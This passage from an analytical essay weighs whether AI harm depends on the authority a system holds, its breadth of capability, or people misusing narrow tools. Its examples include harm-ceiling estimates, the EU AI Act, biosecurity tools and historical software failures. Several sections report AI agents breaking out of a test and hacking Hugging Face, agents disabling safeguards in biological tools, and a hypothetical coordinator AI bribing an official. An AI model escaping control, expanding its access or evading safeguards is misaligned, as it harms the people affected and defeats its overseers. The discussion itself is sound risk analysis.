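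They leave military AI out of their analysis, though it is the one case where Bundy thought a dumb machine might threaten humanity. They also admit that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, but they consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that concentrated control can do harm even when the AI behaves exactly as its operators intend. They don't think concentration alone amounts to a catastrophe, since one would also have to explain why every means of correcting it failed.

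### What Narayanan and Kapoor said later

Kapoor and Narayanan have since revised parts of this view. In May 2026 they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organizations adopt a technology (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026). Slow adoption therefore doesn't limit misuse the way it limits a hospital's use of the technology. Against misuse they rely instead on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

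Two months later, in the conference lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that automates AI research. That is a large exception, since the people who expect such a discontinuity are the ones most worried about AI.

The most damaging revision came in September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI had broken out of a test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, compared with wide deployment, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The 2025 essay had predicted that market forces would mostly push companies to control their AI, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. The concession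 does not change their account of what determines harm, but it weakens their forecast that people will grant authority carefully. If people grant it carelessly, the account gives reason to be quite worried.

They also think much of their view has held up. The agents' behavior became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, as one would expect if danger grows gradually. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still maintained that how quickly people and organizations change limits the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities does.

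### Estimating a ceiling on harm

If harm depends on what a system controls, we should be able to estimate the worst case by examining those things. Williams and Yampolskiy give a procedure for this that works for both thermostats and chatbots.

The analysis begins with a list of everything the system can affect, which Williams and Yampolskiy call its targets. For each target, the analyst imagines that a hostile person has taken control of it and is trying to do as much harm as possible. The analyst uses the resulting damage as the upper limit. Real accidents will almost always fall well below it, because few involve malice. Of 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures, Williams and Yampolskiy found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. They base the limit on a hostile person because the true worst case would be absurdly unlikely or would need a superhuman AI in control.

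The analyst then judges whether people could step in before the damage is done, using four ratings:

- Delay is the time between the system's output and its effect, to the nearest order of magnitude (seconds, hours, days).
- Observability runs from 0, for a complete black box, to 5, for a system whose relevant workings anyone can follow.
- Attention is how much time people spend watching the system when nothing seems wrong, or how long they leave it between checks.
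- Correctability runs from 0, when nobody can fix a failure, to 5, when fixing it is trivial.

Suppose a simple program controls the chemicals in the drinking water of a city of 200,000 people. It runs one pump that adds caustic soda to protect the pipes and another that adds chlorine to kill germs, and it reorders both chemicals when stocks run low. Assume that a full overdose of caustic soda would kill one in every 1,000 people who drank the water, and that a long spell without chlorine would kill one in 5,000. All these figures are invented.

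| Target | What a hostile person would do | Ceiling | Delay | Observability | Time between checks | Correctability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caustic soda pump | Run it at full speed | 200 deaths | Hours | 4 | 6 hours | 4 |
| Chlorine pump | Switch it off | 40 deaths | Days | 4 | 6 hours | 5 |
| Chemical orders | Order useless stock | $300,000 | Weeks | 5 | 1 month | 4 |

Williams and Yampolskiy don't combine the ratings into a score, but some arithmetic shows why they matter. Suppose the overdosed water reaches the first homes after two hours, then 20,000 more people every hour until it reaches the last homes after 12. If the attack starts just after a check, the operator finds it six hours later. By then the water has been reaching homes for four hours, and 80,000 people have drunk it. Assuming the operator can warn everyone at once, 80 people die instead of 200. With hourly checks,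 the operator would catch the overdose before it left the plant, and nobody would die.

Those checks depend on accurate readings. If the operator's screen shows whatever the program reports, a hostile person could fake a normal result. Observability would then fall to about 0, and the toll would return to 200. Williams and Yampolskiy assess targets one at a time, so an analyst could easily miss this combination.

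The city could also install a caustic soda pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. Without any change to the software, that pump's ceiling would drop to zero, and the worst remaining target would be the chlorine pump, with a ceiling of 40 deaths. If the city instead replaced the program with the most capable general AI system available and truly gave it only these three targets, every ceiling in the table would stay the same. This is the best argument for the view that authority decides the scale of harm.

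Williams and Yampolskiy also rate the surroundings. The water system is tightly coupled but linear, which in their scheme gives a medium risk of a system accident. Its energy level is roughly that of a small factory and its technology is well understood, so Williams and Yampolskiy would expect medium damage that reaches bystanders. Energy seems a poor guide here, because it takes little energy to kill many people with a small amount of poison. Their rules for acting on the ratings are more useful. Where a target could do great damage, they want human oversight and safeguards that contain no AI, however simple the system. Robotic welding equipment has several layers of protection for this reason, though its control system is simple.

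The ceiling is an estimate that depends heavily on how many further failures the analyst assumes. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component controlling cooling at a nuclear plant. One analyst might put the worst case at a lost day of work, because there is a backup. Another might assume that the backup also fails and the plant loses its core, and a third that the containment fails as well and the meltdown harms millions.

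Estimates of the most damage a system could do can be wrong even in simple cases. One analysis estimated that a hostile person controlling a robot vacuum cleaner could do a few hundred dollars' worth of damage, mostly by knocking over furniture. It then had to add a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. If analysts can miss a risk like that, a published estimate of the maximum damage for a power grid deserves some suspicion.

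The estimate also depends on the number of copies, as it did for the infusion pumps. If 50 such cities shared a vendor that could update every controller overnight, the maximum would be 10,000 deaths.

### Use and capability in EU law

The European Union's AI Act regulates on the basis of both authority and capability. It places strict requirements on many systems because of how people use them, whether those systems are narrow or general.

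The Act has a separate category for the largest general models, based on their capabilities and reach. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) quote the Act's definition of systemic risk in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health and safety. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the risk increases with capabilities and reach.

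The two tests overlap more than this suggests. The same recital lists a model's autonomy and its access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk, and both depend largely on deployment. Treating capability separately still makes sense, because whoever releases a general model can't know every use customers will find for it, and a regulator who waited to see those uses would act late.

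The Act's definition of systemic risk leaves out narrow systems, even those with enormous reach. A single-purpose program on a billion phones could do harm across a whole society, but it would not count because it isn't a general-purpose model. Other rules might cover it.

### Authority that nobody granted

The main objection to this view, already part of Krakovna's argument, is that a broadly capable actor may acquire authority that nobody gave it. A list of its official targets would then be a poor guide to the harm it could do.

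Williams and Yampolskiy say that AI can do harm only through the power people put directly in its control, but they limit this claim to the technology of 2021. They also rate a system's "escape potential" from 0 to 3. A level 2 system deliberately tries to hack its environment, and they recommend standard cybersecurity, as if against a weak human adversary. A level 3 system has the ability and the drive to get through most security, and they recommend cutting it off from outside networks. In 2021 they put only a hypothetical artificial general intelligence at level 3. They knew of AI programs that had broken out of games, but of none that could establish itself on remote computers.

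Since then, agents have exceeded their limits outside the laboratory, most prominently when OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Defenders of the authority view reply that people made this possible. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, says that OpenAI had given its agents "delegated discretion", the freedom to choose how to pursue a task, and that they used it to expand their access. Singh blames the conditions OpenAI set more than the agents' autonomy. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators who focus on the model's behavior and neglect management's decisions risk giving the company a defense.

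This reply is persuasive about who is responsible, but as an account of what limits the harm, it risks becoming true by definition. If every successful break-in is taken to show that somebody carelessly granted access, no event could count against the view. To avoid this, its defenders must claim that ordinary, available precautions would have prevented the break-in.

Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they also call the control of AI agents an unsolved problem, and they expect it to keep pace with capabilities only if companies and governments invest enough in it. So their argument holds for the agents of 2026, but it will hold for later ones only if that investment is made.

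Where a system ends up still matters a great deal after it escapes. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) described the immediate consequences of the incident as limited, but said the same behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. A capable system that escapes into a network with nothing dangerous on it gains little. A city that keeps its water-treatment dosing pumps small is safer from escaped AI systems, human intruders and ordinary software bugs.

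Breadth also affects how close a system comes to its ceiling. The ceiling is based on a hostile person, who can think of running a pump while faking its readings. The simple dosing program will almost never do both by accident, but a general AI system with the same controls might search for that combination if it were pursuing the wrong goal.

It could also make the list of targets much longer. For the simple program, an engineer can write the list in an afternoon and be fairly sure it is complete. For a general system with a network connection, the list would have to include the operator's email, the alarm settings, the vendor's update server and anything reachable from those. The engineer would also have to know how secure each one is against an intruder that can keep trying without rest.

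## The view that people with narrow tools are the greater danger

The hostile person in Williams and Yampolskiy's procedure is imaginary, but some real people want to kill or rob large numbers of others. Such a person can already plan, lie, rent a building and buy equipment. If they lack one difficult skill, a system with only that skill might be all they need.

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay in the AI news publication Transformer, argues that a model with powerful biological capabilities would be enough for an expert to develop a new biological weapon, even if the model weren't AGI. Many organizations are building such models. The essay makes the same argument about damaging cyberattacks. It warns that people who doubt AGI is coming, or who are tired of arguments over how to define it, may dismiss every catastrophic AI risk along with it. Because AI is far better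 at some things than others, the essay predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

Some of this evidence fits the argument badly. Transformer's example of manipulation is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose extreme flattery of users may have played a part in several suicides, but GPT-4o is a general AI system. A system with one dangerous skill and mediocre ability at everything else would also be general, because it could still do many things. The essay mostly supports the claim that one dangerous skill can be enough to cause harm, whatever else the system can do.

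Transformer also compares such a model to a toddler with a gun. The comparison fits accidents better than planned attacks. Unlike a toddler, a malicious expert can choose a target and get past a guard, and needs the model for only one part of the plan.

Transformer claims only that the dangers of narrow AI may arrive much sooner, and it accepts that some risks, such as loss of control, rely on AGI. The conclusion that the dangers of narrow AI are also greater needs a further premise, perhaps that people have done nearly all the deliberate harm so far and will go on doing most of it.

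### A drug that passes every trial

Since 2014, AI safety researchers have argued over a thought experiment in which nobody intends any harm. A program is brilliant at designing medicines and does nothing else. Its goal is to reduce human mortality 50 years from now. To pass regulators' trials, its drugs must show a few years with no deaths and some improvement in health. The program designs a drug that does well in the trials but, years later, kills or sterilizes the people who took it. Fewer people are then alive in year 50, so fewer die that year.

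To see why the program would count this as success, suppose 8 billion people are alive and 1% of them die in a year, which is 80 million deaths. With half the population and the same death rate, there would be 40 million deaths, a 50% improvement.

The harm comes from a badly stated goal and a safety check that covers a much shorter period than the goal does. Regulators, factories and doctors do everything else in good faith, so the program never has to escape from its computer or understand politics.

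One objection is that epidemiologists normally divide deaths by population. Halving the population leaves this death rate unchanged, and sterilizing people raises it because the population gets older. Using the rate fixes one mistake in the goal, though another goal could contain a different one.

Another objection is that a program with no understanding of human minds has no reason to hide anything. Its operators could ask for the whole plan, read that the drug kills people, and change the goal. But the program might produce only a molecule and a table of predicted benefits. Any explanation of a drug's effects over 50 years would have to leave things out, and someone who read "reduced mortality" might not ask how the program had achieved it.

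The strongest objection is that this program isn't very narrow. Ordinary drug-design software predicts what a molecule will do in a body, but this program also has to predict the size of the world's population half a century ahead. It is so dangerous because its goal covers everyone alive, even though its skill is narrow. Still, it couldn't plan for what people would do once patients fell ill, whereas a general system might.

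### The 2022 demonstration

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, deliberately used their own drug-discovery software to propose toxic molecules. The organizers of a Swiss arms control conference had invited the company to talk about how people could misuse AI in drug discovery. Within hours the software generated 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic.

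*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from King's College London, where Lentzos works, calls the 40,000 molecules highly toxic, but the new ones were only predicted to be. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the scientists chose not to narrow the list further.

Making a weapon takes much more than a list of candidate molecules. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense researcher, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that past weapons programs had repeatedly found that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". She thought regulating such software could be premature until someone showed that it readily helped people develop weapons. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher who also took no part in the work, thought that producing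 so many candidates so easily could still speed up weapons development. Some of the molecules were already known weapons, which an attacker could have looked up without the software.

The software contributed only chemistry, while people came up with the idea of misusing it and decided when to stop. The idea came to them only after an outside invitation. King's College London quotes the scientists as saying, "The thought had never previously struck us".

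### Specialized biological models in 2025 and 2026

Attention has since moved from chemistry toward biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Analysts examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

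Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the report of that name, puts the share of leading tools with high misuse potential at 23%. If both figures describe the same 57 tools, as they appear to, about 13 were potentially dangerous and eight of those were fully open. Eight is a small number on which to base a percentage, but nobody can recall those tools.

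The analysts found no correlation between a tool's usefulness for misuse and how easily people could get it, so developers were apparently not restricting the riskier tools more tightly. BISI adds that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that safeguards on specialized tools tend to lag behind those on general-purpose AI. This is good evidence for one part of the view, because a government that watched only general-purpose systems would overlook some of the least protected tools.

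Specialized systems can also perform better at their task. *AIxBio horizon scan spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a November 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose DNA models did worse than specialized ones at predicting gene expression (how active a gene is). Further training may close the gap, and both kinds of model are narrow compared with a chatbot.

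But these tools are hard to use. A user has to know which one suits the task, prepare the inputs, write scripts and interpret technical results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general AI agents could do much of this work. The Forum says agents may lower the barriers for people who couldn't otherwise use the tools, and may raise the "ceiling of harm" by helping experts create something worse than they could have before. ("Ceiling" here has a looser meaning than the damage possible through what a system controls.) In recent tests, agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. Other experiments suggest that safeguards inside the tools won't be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

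The Forum concludes that the risks emerge from agents and tools working together, and that testing either one alone may not reveal them. If so, the most worrying case in 2026 is a person with a general AI system that operates narrow tools for them, and no longer a person with a narrow tool.

It is much less clear how likely this is to end in an attack. The Forum calls its brief preliminary and uses "may" in most of its claims about harm from agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI gives substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but larger studies are needed to confirm this. Most evaluations test one tool at a time, so they could overestimate or underestimate the risk. Some defenses don't depend on settling this. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order whether a person,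 a narrow model or a general agent designed the sequence.

Narrow AI is already commonly misused in more ordinary ways. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about the report, mentions a study of 20 popular "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Nineteen of them specialized in undressing women. The press release also mentions underground markets where criminals can buy ready-made AI tools for cyberattacks. The user of a nudify app needs only a photograph and a motive, so the person has to supply hardly any of the breadth the tool lacks. The harm to the victim can be severe, but no single image threatens a whole society.

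### Which harms need an agent with its own aims

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for AI to escape everyone's control. It must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. A person who misuses a narrow tool already has the harmful intention and can often find the opportunity, so the tool has to provide only some of the capability.

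Other large harms also don't require an AI with its own aims. A small elite could use automated surveillance and policing to hold on to power, and the more of that work it automated, the fewer people it would need to keep loyal. Narrow systems may be particularly well suited to manipulation because developers can collect feedback from huge numbers of people, and the data stays useful because human psychology changes slowly. If one system ran an essential service everywhere, a single bug could make the service fail without anyone intending harm.

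| Harm | Does the AI need aims of its own? | Where the intention comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon designed with a specialized model | No | The attacker |
| Propaganda, or manipulation of particular politicians | No | Whoever runs the campaign |
| Permanent rule by a small group | No | The group |
| Failure of a centrally run service | No | Nobody |
| Gradual loss of human influence to systems that pursue measurable targets | Disputed | The targets, or goals the systems learned from them |
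| AI takeover against everyone's wishes | Yes | The AI system |

Two AI safety researchers argued at length about the gradual loss of influence. In this scenario, companies, police forces and politicians use AI to pursue whatever is easy to measure. For example, a police system that has to reduce reported crime might discourage people from reporting it. Machine reasoning gradually becomes more effective than human reasoning, and society ends up working to improve the measurements.

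The critic read this as a warning about narrow systems without aims, and doubted that such systems could cause the harm described. Training a system on results that arrive within minutes is much easier than training it on whether a kind of extortion leads to an arrest months later. Suppressing complaints while the public fights back would take long-term planning across many areas of life. A system capable of that would be a general agent with bad goals, which is a different and more familiar worry. The critic also expected governments to restrict any technology that was plainly doing enormous harm, as they usually try to.

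The researcher who had proposed the scenario replied that it rested on measurable goals being easier to pursue, so that organizations that pursue them tend to beat those that don't. It had never depended on the systems being narrow or lacking aims, and systems trained on tasks of up to a month might well learn to plan over years. On this account, a social media feed that happens to polarize its users isn't really steering society, because making it better at its job wouldn't necessarily make it better at polarizing people.

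The critic accepted the correction about what the scenario meant but still disagreed about how likely trained systems were to learn such goals. The critic's original point stands up well for the comparison with narrow systems. A narrow system can do a great deal of damage if a person directs it or nobody opposes it. An AI system or person needs the persistence and broad skills that MIRI described to keep doing damage while people actively try to stop it.

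### A general system made of narrow ones

Narrow systems might also combine with each other. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translation or engineering design, rather than a single agent that can do everything. Developers already build this way. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for vision, planning and speech recognition.

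Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor and each service as a tile. Enough small tiles can cover as large a floor as big ones can. When someone requests a task that no service covers, a service that develops new services builds one that does. A collection that can extend itself this way can learn and do an indefinitely broad range of things, so Drexler calls it general artificial intelligence, though without a single mind or set of goals.

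Drexler thought this made the question of what AI systems might choose to do more tractable, and drew more attention to what people might choose to do with them. The remaining risks he listed included groups of connected services that start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and services that help bad actors.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) update the idea for AI agents that communicate and share work. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general enough alone. For example, four agents could produce a financial report that none of them could write alone, with one assigning the parts, a second finding company filings, a third extracting the figures and a fourth analyzing the trends.

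The change from a network to a general system could be sudden if someone introduced better software for assigning tasks, and people might not notice it. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical study of groups of agents, similarly concludes that an operator could push a group into a coordinated state just by improving how its members communicate, and that tests of individual agents wouldn't detect the change. In that model, however, crude agents can sustain a division of labor between a coder and a reviewer but not a whole organization.

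Whether such an assembly is narrow or broad depends on which tasks it can do. The talking car has many components but is still fairly narrow, like the Waymo car. Drexler's collection can do tasks that nobody planned for, so it is a general AI system even if its parts are narrow.

The failures of a system made of several narrow tools are harder to classify. Suppose a shipping company connects a translation service, a booking service and a payment service, with a coordinating program that decides when to use each. The translation service renders "flammable" as "non-flammable", the booking service puts the cargo beside a heat source, and the ship catches fire. This is a failure of one narrow system that spread because the services were connected. The same mistake could have happened if a tired clerk had passed the information between three separate programs.

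In another case, customs officers are holding up a delivery and the coordinator has a deadline to meet. It uses the translation service to write to an officer in the officer's own language, and the payment service to send a bribe. Every service works correctly, so an inspector who tested them one by one would find nothing wrong. This is a broadly capable actor's failure because the harm comes from how the coordinator chose to combine the services. Investigators could ask of any such accident whether repairing one component would have prevented it, as it would have in the fire but not in the bribery.

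### Who supplies the breadth

If a person causes a disaster with a narrow tool, breadth of capability might seem not to have mattered, because the tool had none. The person could plan, travel and lie, but nearly all human attackers have always been able to do that. On this view, these shared abilities can't explain why some attacks kill many more people than others, so the explanation must lie in the attackers' tools, materials and opportunities. The view implies that regulators should look for dangerous skills in any system and pay little attention to how general the system is.

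The same disaster can also be read as harm by a broadly capable actor, made up of the person and the tool together. The software in the 2022 demonstration produced 40,000 molecules and hurt nobody, because no one carried out the remaining steps. Anyone who did would need to be competent at several very different things and to adapt when one went wrong. The tool adds one skill, and the person's other abilities make possible plans that the tool could never carry out alone.

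The second reading is closer to the truth for catastrophes, because every plausible route from a narrow design tool to mass deaths involves someone or something with broad abilities. Even the drug that passes every trial needs regulators, manufacturers and doctors. The reading is much weaker for smaller harms such as fake nude images, where the app does nearly everything. The view does refute the idea that the broad abilities have to be the AI's.

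That leaves open which ability is scarce. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or enable novices with little knowledge. If experts gain the most, specialized skill is scarce, and narrow tools deserve most of the concern. If novices gain the most, they must be getting help with the whole plan, including choosing tools and recovering from mistakes, which a narrow tool can't provide. The Frontier Model Forum takes both possibilities seriously, but its evidence that agents can choose and operate biological tools mainly concerns novices. Those tests cover an early part of the work and don't show that a novice could complete the rest.

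## The worst failures of narrow systems

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker rated the failures of narrow AI as moderate, about as serious as ordinary cybersecurity failures. Engineers have let single-purpose software control dangerous and expensive things for decades, so there are plenty of accidents to check this rating against. The table lists eight well-documented cases. Each system could do only its own job, and no attacker had taken control of any of them.

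| System | What it controlled | Reach of the fault | Harm | Time from first harm until people stopped it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | A radiation beam | 11 machines | 6 massive overdoses, at least 2 deaths | 20 months | Regulators halted routine use |
| Patriot, 1991 | Where a radar looked for missiles | 1 battery | 28 deaths, 97 wounded | Army knew of the fault 2 weeks before | New software, a day late |
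| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | The angle of the tail stabilizer | Nearly 400 jets | 346 passengers and crew killed | 4½ months | Regulators grounded the jets |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Stock orders | 1 of 8 servers at first | Over $460 million | 45 minutes | Staff shut it down |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Security checks inside Windows | 8.5 million computers | Perhaps $5.4 billion at large US companies | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, days to repair | Technicians, mostly by hand |
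| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | The network address of a database | Thousands of companies | Lost business, no agreed total | About 15 hours | Engineers, by hand |
| Horizon, from 1999 | Post Office branch accounts | Thousands of branches | Over 900 convictions, over £1 billion in compensation | About 20 years | A court ruling |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | Welfare debts | About 433,000 people | A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts | Over 4 years | A legal challenge |

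On the severity scale from Saeri and colleagues, the 737 MAX reaches level 4, "severe", for its deaths, and Knight Capital, CrowdStrike, Horizon and Robodebt reach it for their financial losses, so "moderate" is too mild a description. Level 5 begins at a million deaths, about 2,900 times as many as the two Boeing crashes caused. Financial losses have come closer to level 5, with the CrowdStrike estimate at about a twentieth of the $100 billion threshold.

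### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, treated shallow tumors with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumors, it aimed a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target to produce X-rays, which a filter then weakened and evened out. If the strong beam came on with no target or filter in its path, the patient would get an enormous overdose. Mechanical locks and separate circuits prevented this on an older model, the Therac-20. The manufacturer, AECL, left some of these off the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

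In March 1986 an experienced operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e". The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it missed the correction because the operator finished it within that time. The machine moved the X-ray target out of the way but left the beam at X-ray strength. The console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed. Because the machine often paused over trivial problems, the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again. The patient was due 180 rads, but later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months later, and the same fault killed another patient at the hospital that spring.

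An earlier warning came in June 1985, when a patient in Georgia told the technician "You burned me" and the technician replied that this was impossible. After an overdose in Ontario, AECL improved a switch and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, though it had never established what went wrong. In February 1986 it gave a hospital in Washington State two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have burned a patient there. The physicist at the Tyler hospital found the typing fault by practicing with the operator until they could edit quickly enough to trigger it on demand.

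AECL then told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape over the contacts. In January 1987, a different bug caused a sixth overdose. The program skipped a safety check whenever a certain counter was zero, and because the counter could not exceed 255, it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The next month, US and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment. The eventual repairs included a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, attributes two deaths to the machine. A third overdosed patient died of complications but already had terminal cancer.

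The Therac-20 had the same typing bug as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited prescriptions in unusual ways kept blowing the Therac-20's fuses, and a physicist eventually traced the failures to the bug. The hardware kept the beam from coming on, so the bug injured nobody. The two machines had nearly the same breadth of capability, but the bug did more harm in the Therac-25 because its designers had let the software control more.

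### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used Patriot batteries to shoot down Iraqi Scud missiles. A battery tracked a missile by predicting where it would be next and processing only the radar signal from that area. The prediction required an accurate time.

The battery's clock counted tenths of a second from startup, and the program multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer cut the number off after 24 binary digits. Each tick therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the time was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 meters in that time, and GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, put the resulting tracking error at 687 meters. MacKenzie adds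 that programmers had recently installed a more accurate time conversion but missed one of the places that needed it, so the program mixed more and less accurate times.

On February 11, the Army learned from Israeli data that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate the battery would lose its target after about 20 hours. Army officials corrected the software within days, but they assumed that nobody ran a battery that long. They warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Switching the battery off and on again would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

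On February 25, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to fire at a Scud, which hit an Army barracks. The missile killed 28 Americans and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97. The corrected software arrived the next day.

It is debatable how much of this harm the software caused, because Iraqi soldiers launched the missile and a working battery might have missed it. The fault only removed a protection, so the most harm it could allow depended on what the battery was guarding and what the enemy fired at it.

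### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a function in the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the plane's nose down when the nose pointed too high. It relied on only one of the plane's two angle sensors, so one faulty sensor could activate it by mistake.

On October 28, 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air jet in Indonesia gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance notes didn't mention the switches. The next day, another crew on the same plane countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A rescue diver died during the recovery.

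Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to correct an MCAS misfire, and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance expected them to react in about four seconds. But Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, and in 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a misfire in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or its own customers about this test.

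In December 2018, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never repaired MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 jets would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. The estimate assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If five in 100 failed, simple scaling would give about 75 crashes and 14,500 deaths. The FAA let the jets keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, which the agency expected by July 2019.

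On March 10, 2019, a bad sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and all 157 people on board died. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days. The FAA later required MCAS to use data from two sensors, according to KSL's *US House report*. Boeing lost billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020).

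### Trading and shared infrastructure

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US stocks, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. Its technicians had installed new trading code on seven servers and missed an eighth. The new code reused an old switch that still turned on an abandoned function on the eighth server. That function kept sending orders to the market because programmers had removed, long before, the check that stopped it when an order was complete. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the system made about 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

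Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody treated them as alarms. Once trading went wrong, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made those servers run the abandoned function too. Knight needed a rescue from investors within days. Much of the money Knight lost went to the other side of its trades, so society lost far less than Knight did.

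The security company CrowdStrike caused a much wider failure on July 19, 2024. Its software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, and the company regularly sends it small files describing new threats. One of these files made the software try to read a 21st piece of data where only 20 existed, which crashed the whole computer. Many computers then crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a computer that can't start can't easily receive a repair, so technicians had to go from machine to machine deleting it. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies alone, excluding Microsoft.

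On October 20, 2025, a single empty address record caused an outage at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies. Two copies of a program kept the network address of a major database up to date. One copy fell behind and installed an old set of addresses just before the other deleted that set as out of date, leaving the record empty, so other computers couldn't find the database. Engineers restored the address in about three hours, but by then other Amazon services that depended on the database had developed their own problems, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Banks, messaging apps and games failed, although nothing was wrong with most of their own software.

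### Official decisions

From 1999, the UK Post Office used Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, to keep the accounts of its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made money appear to be missing. The Post Office held sub-postmasters liable for these shortfalls, so many paid from their own savings, and it prosecuted hundreds for theft or false accounting. Defendants had little chance of proving that the software was wrong, because the law in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence.

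The sub-postmaster Alan Bates questioned an unexplained shortfall in 2000. In 2019, in a case that Bates led, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. By then courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024. In 2025 a public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

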